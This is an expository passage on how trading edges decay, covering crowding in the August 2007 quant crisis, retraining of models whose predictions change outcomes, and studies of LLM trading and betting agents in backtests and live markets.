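Shleifer and Vishny argue that other investors may not step in to collect the 31%, because outsiders lack the experience and reputation to raise money quickly for such specialised trades, and insiders are already fully invested. They accept that a large enough group of investors with secure funds would remove the problem. How much this limits arbitrage therefore depends on who holds the position and on what terms they borrowed, and a backtest of the signal would not show either.

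### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, which choose trades by computer model, lost money at the same time. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. These funds balanced purchases against short sales so that general market moves would not affect them, and the S&P 500 rose on the first two days of heavy losses.

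Funds do not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Over the same period, the assets of equity hedge funds in one large database grew to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline in returns to several causes, including competition, better technology and calmer markets.

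Many funds responded to lower returns by increasing their leverage, borrowing more to hold larger positions. In 1998 the simulated strategy earned 0.57% a day with $2 of positions, long and short combined, for every $1 of capital. In 2007 it needed almost $9 of positions per $1 of capital to earn as much.

On 7, 8 and 9 August the strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% before extra leverage. With $8 of positions per $1 of capital, it lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. On 10 August it gained 5.92% before extra leverage, which left it down only 0.43% for the week. Funds that had cut their positions on the way down missed much of the recovery.

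Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales would have moved prices against every fund with similar positions, leading those funds to sell too. The rebound is good evidence for this, because prices would be unlikely to recover in a day if the strategies had simply stopped working. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because it rests on simulations and they had no access to the funds' records. In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling to 45 minutes on 1 August and the morning and early afternoon of 6 August. They also found signs that the trouble ran from July to the end of the year, longer than the rebound suggests.

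The funds held similar positions because they had studied the same historical data, found the same anomalies and often used the same commercial risk software. This overlap was dangerous even if their signals were right. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that all buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. If one fund liquidates, all of them lose money, whatever the strategy normally earns.

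In the model of competing traders, if one of the nine suddenly sells its $10 million position, the price falls by 10 basis points and each of the others loses $10,000 on paper, which is all the profit it expected to earn. Sharing a signal therefore reduces each trader's profit and also exposes that profit to sudden sales by the others, a risk that a trader with no rivals would not face.

Past returns gave little warning. The simulated strategy had come through the August 1998 crisis, when Russia defaulted on its debt, almost unharmed. Its three-day loss in 2007 was 7.6 standard deviations, judged by its daily swings in 2006, and a loss that large ought to be practically impossible. Crowding itself partly caused the calm, because funds that buy falling shares and sell rising ones dampen price movements for as long as they keep trading. As Capital Gains points out, money flowing into a strategy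 can also push prices in the direction the strategy predicts, which makes its recent record look better as the danger grows.

### When an edge recovers or need not shrink

Once some traders have left, those who remain may earn more. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) treats this as a kind of evolution, in which strategies compete for profit as species compete for food. When too much money follows one strategy, returns fall and money leaves. Returns then improve, which attracts money again. Khandani and Lo compare this to insurance against natural disasters, where too much capital drives premiums down until a disaster ruins the weakest insurers, and then premiums rise. On this view an edge can come back, and a strategy that scores badly today may be worth keeping. But the hypothesis doesn't predict how long a cycle lasts, so it can fit almost any history of returns and is hard to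 test.

The model of competing traders leaves out such cycles. It also assumes that everyone knows the size of the mispricing, acts at once, has the same skill and is certain to be paid when the price corrects. Traders of unequal skill would divide the profit differently. Traders who colluded could act as a single trader and leave 50 basis points, no matter how many of them there were.

The most important assumption is that *M* is a mistake, but some returns are payment for bearing a risk. Homeowners pay more for hurricane insurance than they expect to claim, and insurers can all know this without the difference disappearing. It shrinks only if more people become willing to bear the risk. But published anomalies that researchers explained by risk have not lasted better than the rest.

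Past returns are often a poor guide to which kind of return a strategy earns. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble that pays $100,000 with probability 98% and loses $1 million with probability 2%, for an average payoff of $78,000. Someone who watched 30 independent rounds would have a 55% chance of seeing no loss, and would then estimate the average payoff at $100,000.

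## Can retraining keep a predictor accurate when its predictions change the outcome?

When a model's predictions get worse, its owner usually retrains it on recent data, which is a sensible response to drift. But if the model's own predictions changed the data, the retrained model will change the data again, and the process may never end. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it ends.

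### How a model changes its own data

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be its loss, or penalty for error, on a case *z*. Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases that arises once model *θ* is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

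PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Checking for stability only requires testing other models on the data already collected, while checking for optimality would require testing each one on the data it would itself produce.

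### When retraining settles

Suppose a share would rise 100 basis points tomorrow if nobody predicted it. An analyst publishes a forecast of *θ*, so traders buy today, and tomorrow's rise averages only 100 − *sθ*. The analyst retrains by setting each new forecast to the average outcome that followed the last one, which minimizes squared error.

With *s* = 0.5, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0 gives forecasts of 100, 50, 75 and 62.5, which settle near 66.7, where the forecast comes true. With *s* = 1.2, it gives 100, −20 and 124, and the swings keep growing. A forecast of 45.5 would come true in this case, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it.

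The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers both cases. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance the cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, raising the forecast by 10 lowers every outcome by 10*s*, so *ε* = *s*.

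The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. When the curve is sharp, a small change in the data moves the best values only a little. The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit, so when *β* is large, new data can move the parameters a lot. The slope of the squared error (*z* − *θ*)² is 2(*θ* − *z*), which changes by 2 for each unit of either *θ* or *z*. Both constants are therefore 2, their ratio is 1, and the analyst's retraining converges if *s* is below 1.

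Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. With *s* = 0.5, the distance halves each time, from 66.7 to 33.3 to 16.7. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed problems in which retraining never converges because *ε* is too large, or because the loss lacks strong convexity or smoothness. So none of the conditions can be dropped in general, though retraining may still converge on a particular problem that violates them.

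An analyst who suspects a strong response has better options than repeated retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that when the response is linear, as it is here, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. When *s* = 1.2, the forecast first changes by 100 and then by −120. The ratio of these changes is −1.2, so the analyst can go straight to the accurate forecast of 100/2.2, or 45.5. The paper also shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge. If the analyst divides each new forecast by 1.5, the forecasts settle at 37.0, but the price then rises by 55.6. The penalty makes the forecast stable but wrong, and the analyst still has to correct for it.

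### Why a stable model can be a poor one

The stable forecast in the share example is also optimal, as long as the spread of outcomes around their average doesn't depend on the forecast. In general, though, a stable model can be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available, and retraining leads directly to it.

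The example is abstract, but it fits a video platform that chooses a level of promotion *θ* between 0 and 1. Each unit of promotion earns *z*, and the total cost is *θ*²/2. Promotion makes the video popular, so *z* = 0.75*θ*. At full promotion the platform earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An analyst who treats *z* = 0.75 as fixed will calculate that cutting promotion to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. After the cut, *z* falls to 0.56 and profit falls to 0.14. The next retraining cuts promotion to 0.56, and eventually promotion and profit both approach zero. At zero the data give no reason to resume promotion, since promoting a video that nobody watches looks like a waste of money. All the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, with *ε* = 0.75 and *γ* = *β* = 1.

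Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues point out that this distance can be so large that the bound excludes no model. In their example, retraining converges to the worst model whenever *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*.

The platform's loss is a business result, but stability can also differ from optimality when the loss is forecasting error, as in a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues. To illustrate, suppose that a forecast *f* of the chance of heads makes the actual chance 0.7 + 0.25(*f* − 0.5). The stable forecast is 0.767, which matches the actual chance it produces and has an average squared error of 0.179. A forecast of 0.9 makes the actual chance 0.8, so it is off by 0.1, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.170, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided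 and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An owner who sees the error fall after deployment can't tell from that alone whether learning or steering caused it.

Accuracy after deployment is a poor goal on its own, especially when predictions can influence serious outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, the patients die and the predictions look accurate. A model that predicts readmission can have the opposite problem. A nurse who follows up with high-risk patients may keep them out of hospital, and each readmission the nurse prevents makes the model look less accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction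 of social events is always achievable, however people respond, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Applicants who adapt to the rule

The most studied special case is strategic classification, in which people alter their features to obtain a decision they want. A person with features *x* changes them to whichever *x*′ gives the largest value of

*u*(*x*′, *θ*) − *c*(*x*′, *x*)

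where *u* is the benefit of the decision that model *θ* would make and *c* is the cost of the change. Researchers usually assume that the change leaves the true outcome alone. For example, an applicant who closes unused credit lines may look safer to a bank without becoming any more likely to repay.

Suppose a bank has one past applicant at each whole-number score, and only those at 600 or above repay. Before anyone adapts, a cutoff of 600 produces no errors. Now suppose applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get a loan. Once the bank announces the cutoff, the applicants at 580 to 599 move up to 600, and the bank makes 20 bad loans.

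If the bank retrains, it finds that almost everyone who scores exactly 600 defaults, and it raises the cutoff to 601. Applicants raise their scores again, and the cutoff rises one point at a time. At 610, 10 of the applicants at the cutoff will default and 11 will repay, so refusing them all would cause more mistakes than it prevents. Retraining stops there. A cutoff of 620 would have been better, because only people who started at 600 or above can reach it.

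| Cutoff | Mistakes on past applicants | Mistakes once applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 20 |
| 610 | 10 | 10 |
| 620 | 20 | 0 |

A benchmark built from past applicants therefore ranks these three rules in exactly the wrong order. The rule that works best looks too strict until people respond to it. The bank gains from this rule, but reliable applicants at 600 to 619 now have to work to raise their scores.

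The example assumes that every applicant knows the cutoff and reacts at once. In practice, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes, banks keep their models private and applicants may take years to adapt. The damage is therefore slower, so a good first year doesn't show that the rule is safe. Some changes are also real improvements, since an applicant who takes a second job to pass may become more able to repay.

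### Retraining on the whole record

The convergence theorem requires the data to change gradually with the model. Many real decisions have a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half, and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcome gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and no forecast is stable.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) found a way around this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Their result uses regret, a standard measure for algorithms that learn one case at a time, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same cases. An algorithm has no regret if its regret divided by the number of cases, *T*, shrinks to zero as *T* grows. They prove that if the owner picks at random among the *T* models that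 such an algorithm produced, the mixture is stable to within regret/*T*, meaning that no fixed model would do better by more than that amount, on average, on the data that the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

One such algorithm, provided that the loss is strongly convex, is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the threshold example, each forecast after the first is then the average of all past outcomes, and the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, approaching 0.5. In the share example with *s* = 1.2, the forecasts are 0, 100, 40, 44 and 44.8, and they approach 45.5 without any estimate of *s*.

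This result considerably improves on the older theorem, but it is still about stability. In the threshold example, the forecast misses by about one half every time because the outcome always lands on the other side of the threshold. The video platform would still cut its promotion towards zero, only more slowly. Relying on a long history also slows adaptation when the environment drifts. If the share's natural rise changed from 100 to 150 after a thousand rounds, the average of all past outcomes would take a long time to reflect the change. The guarantee would still hold, but the fixed models used for comparison would also perform badly.

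### Measuring the response

An owner needs to know *ε* to use the convergence theorem, but drift makes *ε* hard to estimate. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the analyst forecasts 0 and then 100. If the share's natural rise drops from 100 to 80 between the two forecasts for unrelated reasons, the outcomes are 100 and then 30, and Hardt's method would give *s* = 0.7. Hardt shows that an owner can't use successive models to separate the forecast's effect from drift without further assumptions about how the world changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses retraining when both are present and identifies conditions under which it keeps up, but an owner would still have to find out whether those conditions hold.

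Experiments can show whether predictions change outcomes better than records can. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned in alternating bands, like the squares of a checkerboard. It swaps the predictions at regular intervals and tests whether this makes cases of each kind more or less common. Drift from outside causes should affect both arrangements alike. The detector worked well on simulated data, but in some settings where predictions had no such effect, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance level of 1%.

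Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use a simpler design that assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes. If the outcome occurs with probability *a* under one prediction and *b* under the other, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

This gives 98 cases for a default rate that rises from 10% to 20%, and about 7,200 for a rise from 10% to 11%. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test, because the expected difference only just reaches the threshold for significance and the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would require roughly twice as many cases. A bank may also be unwilling to assign thousands of credit ratings at random, and a hospital should not assign predictions of death that way.

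Random assignment also misses effects that depend on how many people act on a prediction. Sending one driver in a hundred down a side road reveals almost nothing about what happens when every navigation app recommends it. Similarly, a fund that tries out a trading signal with a small sum learns almost nothing about how the signal would perform with a large one.

There is little field evidence to fill the gap. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites work showing that the property website Zillow's price estimates affect sale prices, and that a bank's credit assessment affects a borrower's finances through the interest rate. These studies establish that predictions change outcomes, but estimating *ε* requires much more evidence because it describes how the whole distribution of data moves as the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that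 has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each. Most experiments in the field add an invented response to a real dataset, so they can test an algorithm but can't show how strongly people react. Newer statistical methods help only in part. The estimates in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describe sensitivity near deployed models, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds for every model the owner might choose.

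The fall in returns after economists publish a trading anomaly is one of the better measurements of how much a predictor decays in use, though it covers only one change, from few people knowing a pattern to many. For most other predictors, a buyer who sees a score on past data has no comparable figure for how far it will fall after deployment. Scores from live use are better, but they can also mislead a buyer who is comparing models. If a bank compares models on data gathered under its old cutoff, it learns which one best fits applicants who adapted to that cutoff.

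## How well do AI agents do in markets, in backtests and with real money?

Another way to measure how a predictor decays in use is to track one signal from before the technology behind it was public until after many traders had it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) did this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. They had GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training data ended. A simulated strategy bought the stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news, changing its positions every day.

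The ratings matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but nobody could have earned that first move by trading after the headline. The strategy's profit came from the next day or two, when prices tended to keep moving the same way, especially for small companies and after bad news. Trading on overnight headlines earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs. Replacing every position daily takes four trades, a purchase and a sale on both the long and short sides, so a cost of 8.5 basis points per trade would erase the return. Lopez-Lira and Tang think that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from the strategy.

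The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory predicts a decline, because investors who use language models should trade on news sooner and leave less later price movement for the strategy to profit from. As they say, the evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A Sharpe ratio from a single quarter also has a standard error of about 2, so much of the starting figure may be luck.

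The fall in returns could also have other causes. Funds may have improved the older software they already used to read news. Share prices fell for most of 2022 and then recovered, which could have affected a strategy that worked best on bad news. GPT-4 was also going out of date, and by 2024 it was rating headlines about products and executives that did not appear in its training data. If the spread of language models was the main cause, returns should have fallen fastest on the headlines that older software misread. Checking this would be a better test than looking at the overall trend.

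### Skill or exposure?

GPT-4 only rated headlines, and a fixed rule did the trading. Later tests let the model decide what to buy and sell, which makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent can earn a high return just by holding shares while the market rises. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to separate the two. (Beta is the market exposure of a portfolio, so one with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as much as the market.)

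The agents choose among 56 large US companies after every fifth market close. Each prompt contains prices, technical indicators, the agent's holdings and up to three recent headlines per company. The model replies with orders, which fill at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs. Wang tested the agents on most of 2026, when a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.1%; 2022, when it lost 18.6%; and 2020, when it crashed, then recovered to end up 17.2%. The six models made 91 runs in total and ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that anyone can download, to mid-size commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

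For each run, Wang fitted the regression

*R*ₜ = *α* + *β*₁*M*ₜ + *β*₂*S*ₜ + *β*₃*G*ₜ + *β*₄*W*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the agent's return on day *t* above what short-term government debt paid, and *M*ₜ is the same for the market. *S*ₜ is the return of small companies minus the market's, *G*ₜ is the return of growth companies minus the market's, and *W*ₜ is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The four coefficients measure the agent's exposure to these factors, and *α* is the average return that those exposures don't explain.

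For example, when Wang hid the companies' names, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 3.7% in the 2022 backtest, about 15 points better than the market. It avoided most of the market's fall by keeping much of its money in cash, which gave it a beta of only 0.29. Its alpha was −3.0% a year, so the shares it did own were, if anything, slightly bad choices.

None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year and an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which includes almost no positive values.

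In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. The other 22% is not necessarily skill, because the percentages compare absolute sizes. An agent that gained 7 points from its exposures and lost 2 through its choice of shares would also come out at 78%.

As a second check, Wang replaced the company in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would beat half of these random versions on average, and the real agents beat 54%. They also did not time the market well. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any agent. However, the choice of companies inflated every strategy's returns, because Wang used today's largest companies, which are the ones that went on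 to do well. Holding all 56 in equal amounts gained 40.1%.

### Information from the future

A backtest can also make a bad strategy look good by letting it trade on information before it was published. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they pair a headline from 16:05 with that day's closing price, set at 16:00. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news or a raised forecast and sells short after bad earnings news or a lowered forecast.

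The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on the 2026 data when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were available only from their publication time and trades started at the next open. The 178 headlines published after the close account for the difference. Trades on them appeared to earn 103.0 basis points each under the first method but actually lost 8.3. By subtraction, the other 266 trades lost about 15 basis points each even under the first method, so the rule's entire profit came from news published after the trade's starting price was set.

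The two methods differ in both the news the models see and the price at which they trade, and the price seems to matter more. When Wang let two of the models read the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening price, their returns did not improve, because that price already reflected the news.

This also helps to explain why reading headlines did not measurably improve the agents' returns. The agents sensibly favoured companies with good earnings news, but removing all headlines changed their returns by only −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). Lopez-Lira and Tang had found that share prices reacted to news most slowly at small companies, and Wang tested only large ones. Some of the older signal may remain even among large companies. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headline tone had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, a result unlikely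 to arise by chance, but trading costs of 2.7 basis points per side would have wiped out the gain.

The model's memory is another source of look-ahead. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Yet when Wang reran the agents with the real names and dates visible, they mostly bought more shares. Their average beta rose by 0.21 and their return by 1.3 points, with no sign that they picked better shares.

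Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested memory more directly on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, replaces company names and dates with codes in everything the agent sees. When one model, Step-3.5-Flash, was given only a list of companies and the state of its account, it traded if the names were real, losing 0.16%, but stayed in cash if they were coded. When it could also look up prices, it justified purchases under real names with phrases such as "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices, but cited only price patterns under coded names. The coding had little effect on its median return, which was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with coded ones. Ten models that tried to undo the coding identified both the company and the approximate date in at most 1.5% of attempts.

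KTD-Fin also tests stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten models traded under coded names from January 2024 to April 2026, and five beat the index. Zhu and colleagues split the returns into a part common to all shares, a part from nine investment styles, and selection alpha.

| | Median total return | Average selection alpha, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7 |
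| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a negative figure, and its +0.2 over more than two years is indistinguishable from zero. The agents that beat the index did so mainly by holding volatile shares whose prices had recently risen sharply, a strategy that earned high returns in those years. Conventional machine-learning models did about as well with less risk. The best of them earned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, compared with 1.13 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

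The two studies differ on how bad the agents' choices were. Wang found alphas close to zero, whereas four of the models in KTD-Fin lost 38 to 78 points through selection. Those four traded the most, replacing their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the rest. Some of their loss may therefore be trading costs, which the attribution doesn't separate out. Wang's agents could trade only once every five days, which limited their trading costs.

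### Betting on football

Football betting is a similar market, and each bet has a clear result within two hours. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models historical data, a computer to build forecasts on and a simulated bankroll, and had them bet through the 2023/24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. After each day's matches, the models received the results and new player statistics so they could improve their forecasts during the season.

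The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the fraction of a bankroll to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*))/*r*

where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per pound staked. At even odds *r* is 1, so a bettor who puts the chance at 55% should stake 10%. The formula is unforgiving of mistakes about *p*. If the true chance is 50%, a typical run of 120 such bets has 60 wins and 60 losses, and the bankroll shrinks to 1.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁶⁰, or 55% of its starting value. The bookmakers' margin makes this worse. It was about 5.3%, so a bettor with no knowledge would expect to lose around 5% of every stake.

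| | Average return | Best of five runs | Worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs ended with a profit. The odds predicted the results of the models' bets better than the models did. This is unsurprising, because an agent bets only when its forecast is more optimistic than the odds, and those are the matches where its forecast is most likely to be wrong.

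Many losses had simpler causes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly staking but never managed to use it, and in one run it accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league data contained no matches for it. In one run, GLM-5 stopped betting on Luton for this reason but kept betting on the two other promoted teams. Runs that kept updating their forecasts lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never did. But stronger models were more likely to update, so the gap does not measure the effect of updating alone.

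The season ended before the models' training data did, so remembered results should have helped them. In one run, GPT-5.4's output included Manchester City's 3–0 win over Burnley, but the model then followed its statistical forecast, as instructed. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that the models used remembered results without disclosing it. If the models did, their real forecasting ability was even worse than their measured performance suggests.

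Profit was possible, at least in this season. A person with two years' experience of football models, given a week to prepare, placed 39 bets and gained 5.1%. That person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of a loss, so one season proves little about human skill either. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the 52-point checklist that betting experts had written to grade the strategies, its score on the checklist rose to 55%. It still lost money, but its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%, so its earlier losses were partly due to its choice of method.

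### Agents in live markets

Live trading keeps agents from using information from the future, but it yields only one sample, which can't be repeated. The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading agents for the public. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes two of its fleets of agents.

In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, traded twelve memecoins (tokens with no business behind them) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a token had to rise about 4.7% between purchase and sale for an agent to break even. Only 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about half its value. Users as a group still withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so larger accounts must have done better or traded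 less. The high fees make these results a poor test of whether the agents could choose tokens well.

The second, better fleet had more than 500 agents, which traded perpetual futures between June and August 2026. These are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money but followed live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, while a sample of human traders on the same exchange made money on 50%. Over a week, 15% of agents and 53% of humans were in profit. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. On the other hand, the simulated accounts paid nothing for slippage (the worse price that a real order often gets) and stayed open longer after large losses than real accounts would have.

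By late July the second fleet had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Some of the loss came from poor risk control. The median agent borrowed enough to multiply its position by five whether the market was calm or volatile. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, yet almost half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average position by 39 basis points, but none of the 16 selling rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

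They also compared agents across eight strategy types, six prompt designs and nine groups of users, and found no group that reliably made a profit. The laboratory runs the platform and would have benefited from good results, so its report of these losses is more believable than a report of profits would have been.

Barton and colleagues say that Alpha Arena, a public contest run by nof1, did more than any benchmark to popularise AI trading. It gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the exchange that the second fleet used. Using real money makes such a contest easy to follow but does little to show which model is best. In Barton and colleagues' own tests, agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, and moving a schedule by 15 minutes could turn a gain into a loss. Wang found that two backtests of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage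 points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this instability daily. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded US shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days from mid-April 2026. In the version where agents could search a large set of tools, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by return, but never in the ranking by how well they used the tools. Grok 4.20 had the highest return in that version and the lowest tool score. The tool scores rely partly on another language model's judgement, so they could be stable and still be wrong. But a month's return was clearly a bad guide to the skills *LiveMACE* was designed to measure.

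### When doing little looks like skill

If most active choices lose money, an agent can rank well by making few of them, as the cash-heavy agents that beat the market in 2022 did. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides another example. It tested whether agents could cope with manipulated prices by adding random noise to historical cryptocurrency prices, then false breakouts, then fake signals designed to fool common trading rules. An agent's score combined its return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and largest loss.

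Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 under every condition, which made them look almost perfectly robust. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held, so there was no active trading for false signals to disrupt. Gemma3-27B, which responded to prices, scored 62.7 on clean data and 34.2 once noise was added. A buyer who looked only for a small drop in score would choose the inactive models. TraderBench is also a static test, since it fixes the manipulations in advance. A real manipulator would watch how Gemma3-27B trades and design signals for it, and might find a way to exploit even the agents that seemed steady.

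The newest models also struggled outside finance. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), agents invented small online businesses and tried to run them at a profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 of real money per business. According to Andon Labs' figures, all 15 lost money. The average loss was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2's and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon's.

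GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more. Three days is too short to judge a new business, which has to pay for advertising before it gets repeat customers, and a profit ranking over that period mostly rewards low spending. The test is weak evidence of trading ability, but it does show that models strong enough to finish long software projects had no quick way to make money from strangers, who can ignore an offer or buy elsewhere.

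### Would stronger agents do better?

The obvious objection to the trading results is that the agents were weak. Wang tested small and mid-size models that answered one prompt at a time, had no tools or long-term memory, and read only public headlines. KTD-Fin gave its agents only prices. The agents in KellyBench had no tracking data on player movement during matches and no late team news, which the bookmakers' final odds may already have reflected. Wang accepts that an agent with its own data or a tested signal would be a different system.

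Some evidence suggests that more capable models do better. Over the whole period that Lopez-Lira and Tang studied, GPT-4's ratings produced a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for the older GPT-3.5, while most basic models had negative ratios. In KellyBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models that never lost everything.

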